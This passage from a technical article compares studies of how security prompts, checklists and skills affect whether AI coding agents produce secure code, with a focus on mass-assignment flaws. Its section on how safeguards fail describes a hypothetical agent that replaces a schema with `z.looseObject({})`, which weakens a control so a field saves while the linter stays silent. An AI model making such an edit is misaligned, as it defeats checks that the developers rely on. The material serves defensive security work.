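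SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of tasks, the most of any agent tested, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. The researchers then tried having the agent choose the most relevant weaknesses from a list before writing any code and, separately, naming the correct weakness in the prompt.

| Guidance | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
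|---|---|---|---|
| General security reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79.3% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
| Prompt names the correct weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 72.7% |

Even when the prompt named the correct weakness, the agent securely solved only about six more of the 186 tasks. Asking it to choose the weakness itself brought a similar gain but lowered the share of working solutions by seven points. Some previously secure solutions stopped working, and the researchers suspect this was because the agent concentrated on security and missed other requirements.

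Much of the difference from the replay experiment comes from the baseline prompts. The SusVibes baseline already included instructions to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, while Deng and colleagues' baseline had no such advice. SusVibes therefore measures the effect of adding further guidance to a general security reminder. It has no comparison without the reminder, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reminder itself.

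The kind of guidance differed too. A CWE entry describes a type of mistake but doesn't specify how the project's code should prevent it. An agent given "CWE-915" still has to work out that `role` is privileged and `avatar_url` is not. A skill can contain procedures and code patterns, which are easier to apply.

The flaws in SusVibes are also harder to foresee. One task asks for Django's password check, which must take about as long for an unusable password as for a real one, or an attacker can discover usernames from the difference. Few programmers would think of that unprompted. Many of the replayed flaws were missing checks in small web applications, and unfiltered binding looks more like those. Claude 4 Sonnet also came out in May 2025, more than a year before GPT-5.6-Terra, and no SusVibes result shows how the newer model would respond to the same hints.

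These differences make the replay experiment the better guide to Ana's profile page, but its results would not show whether the security skill also made agents break more features, a problem that SusVibes exposes. A team that adopts a rule file should check that ordinary edits still work and that `role` stays unchanged. SusVibes doesn't directly test for mass assignment, because CWE-915 isn't among the 79 weakness types it covers.

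### Reminders, checklists and second passes

Two other studies help explain why some instructions work better than others. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked five coding assistants to build a login system in Flask, a Python web framework, using four kinds of prompt. The first described the pages. The second added the word "secure". The third attached a checklist from the US standards agency NIST, with items such as password length, limits on failed logins and session timeouts. In the fourth, the assistant received the checklist again, classified the protections in its code as complete, partial or missing, and then fixed the gaps.

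Adding the word "secure" to the prompt brought small and inconsistent gains, the checklist brought clear ones, and the review against the checklist scored highest. In a typical case, none of the five assistants locked an account after repeated failed logins when given the basic prompt. One did with the word "secure", four did with the checklist, and all five did after the review.

Even the basic prompt asked for "production-ready" code, the phrase that did so well in the replay experiment, yet the resulting code lacked many protections. The two results are compatible because the replay tested for one known flaw at a time, whereas Singh and colleagues scored each login system against a long list of controls. Much of that list came from the same NIST document as the prompt that produced the gains, so the gains partly measure whether assistants follow a list they are given, which is relevant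 to rule files.

The study provides no evidence on unfiltered binding. Its prompt specified a table with an email address, a username and a password, so there was no role field to attack, and it required hand-written SQL instead of an ORM.

Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a report from the security company IOActive, tested six levels of security prompting on nine models. Automated detectors scored the generated code for known patterns. Four of the models illustrate the range:

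| Model | No security instruction | "Write secure code" | Examples of secure and insecure code | Model reviews its own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 59.1% | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 54.1% | 51.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 60.3% | 53.9% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

The instruction "Write secure code" raised the scores of the two Claude models and lowered those of the other seven. Code examples led to higher scores than that instruction for all nine models, sometimes by less than a point, and higher scores than no instruction for six. Many of these differences are small. In a separate test at the highest temperature setting, scores from five runs of the same prompts spanned 6.65 points on average. All nine models are now old, so their exact ranking matters less than the advantage of concrete examples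 over a general instruction.

Flood also tested OpenAI's Codex app with and without a security skill. The skill raised the overall security score from 78.7% to 83.8%, and the number of prompts with secure results from 605 to 640 out of 730. The app's underlying model, GPT-5.4, scored 59.5% when called directly, so the software around the model made a bigger difference than the skill.

Asking a model to check its own work seems to help only when it has something specific to check against. The replay's request to review changes barely moved the rate, and self-review scored lower than code examples for seven of Flood's nine models. Singh and colleagues' review did better, but it came with a checklist. (They didn't test a second pass without one, so they can't separate the effect of the list from that of the extra attempt.) For mass assignment, the matrix can serve as the checklist:

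```text
List every route that creates or updates a row. For each one, follow the value
that reaches the database call and list the columns a caller can set. Compare
that list with docs/write-matrix.md. Remove every column the matrix does not
allow, then show me the list again.
```

### Ready-made security skills

The replay experiment used *security-and-hardening*, a skill from a collection by the engineer Addy Osmani. In *Agent Skills*, Osmani argues that agents, like junior programmers, skip design and review steps because those steps are invisible and the reward is for finishing the task. His skills are meant to make those steps part of the work.

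The collection's page recommends this one for handling user input, authentication, data storage or external integrations, which would include a profile page. Claude Marketplaces' *security-and-hardening* summarises its contents as threat modelling, protection against the main OWASP risks, a file of code patterns and rules in three tiers (always do, ask first and never do). The summary mentions access control and "schema validation at boundaries" but not mass assignment.

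Schema validation would stop Ana from setting her own role only if the schema omits `role`. Khan found three registration handlers in generated FastAPI backends whose input schemas included it. General security principles can also leave the field exposed. SeaWork's *security-and-hardening*, a copy of the skill's text, opens by telling the agent to treat every external input as hostile and every authorization check as mandatory. An agent could follow both instructions by validating Ana's input and checking that she is logged in, and still let her set `role`.

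The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Project CodeGuard and OpenAI also publish security instructions for coding agents. These files change, so the reliable way to find out whether one covers this defect is to search the installed copy:

```sh
rg -ni 'mass.assign|over-?post|autobind|CWE-915|req\.body|allow-?list' path/to/rules
```

A match for "allow-list" alone may refer to file types or web addresses. A useful passage prohibits letting the caller choose which columns a handler writes, and preferably shows the safe code for the project's framework. If the rule set has no such passage, the seven rules above can be used alongside the rule set.

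Pinning the skill's version is also worthwhile, because anyone who installs it today may get different text from the one behind the 11.9%. Claude Marketplaces lists its latest update as 21 August 2026, a day after the access date in Deng and colleagues' reference list.

A team can measure the rule file's effect on its own code with the protocol for counting exploitable profile handlers. The team would generate half the samples with the rule file and half without, using the same prompt, model and starting project. This would also show whether combining measures helps, which the replay experiment can't show because it changed only one thing at a time.

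### How the safeguards fail

A rule file fails when the agent can follow it literally and still let users set a sensitive column. "Use DTOs" allows a DTO that includes `role`, and "never trust client input" doesn't specify what to do instead.

The wrapper and lint rule fail when new code reads or writes data in a way they don't cover. They look for `req.body`, but a handler in Next.js, another JavaScript framework, reads the body with `await request.json()`, and a server action may receive a `FormData` object. Prisma's `upsert` puts its values under `create` and `update` instead of `data`. An agent adding a feature in one of these styles could bypass the wrapper without editing it or seeing an error. Whoever introduces a new way of receiving requests therefore has to extend the lint rule at the same time.

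A later edit can also defeat the scaffold while still using it. Suppose someone adds a phone number to the profile form, but it doesn't save because `SelfEdit` doesn't list it. An agent might replace the schema with `z.looseObject({})`, which accepts every field, and copy the result into the record one property at a time. The code still calls `writeRoute`, so the linter reports nothing. In the replay experiment, flaws caused by fixes that weaken a control still returned in about a quarter of runs, even under the two best configurations. The negative authorization tests catch this edit, provided that the agent can't change them without a person's approval.

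Some teams have a second agent check for violations before a merge. It can catch patterns that a lint rule misses but can also raise false alarms. ProjectDiscovery's *Inside the benchmark*, a vendor's comparison of its own scanner with others, lists a mass assignment report on a generated banking application's profile page among Claude's false positives. Sending a request with the disputed field and checking the stored row is a better way to verify a report than asking another model.

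The hardest flaw to prevent is one that the specification requires. Deng and colleagues found a project with an instruction in `CLAUDE.md` to protect an API key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, so that the key could safely go into the public code. The agent followed the instruction. The equivalent for sign-up is a request for "a registration form with name, email, password and role". The agent adds `role` to the `SignUp` schema, the wrapper accepts it, and the linter passes because every column is named.

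The replay experiment included only four flaws of this kind, with 12 runs in each configuration. Such a flaw returned in one run at baseline, three with "ready for production", seven with the detailed technical prompt and none with the security skill. These numbers are too small to rank the measures, but a general request for quality doesn't guarantee that an agent will question an explicit instruction.

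Such a request can be legitimate, for example when the person wants an administrator's page for creating accounts or a choice between student and teacher. Under rule 7, the agent should ask who will use the form and which roles they may choose. The answer determines whether `role` belongs in an administrator's schema or whether the server should set it.
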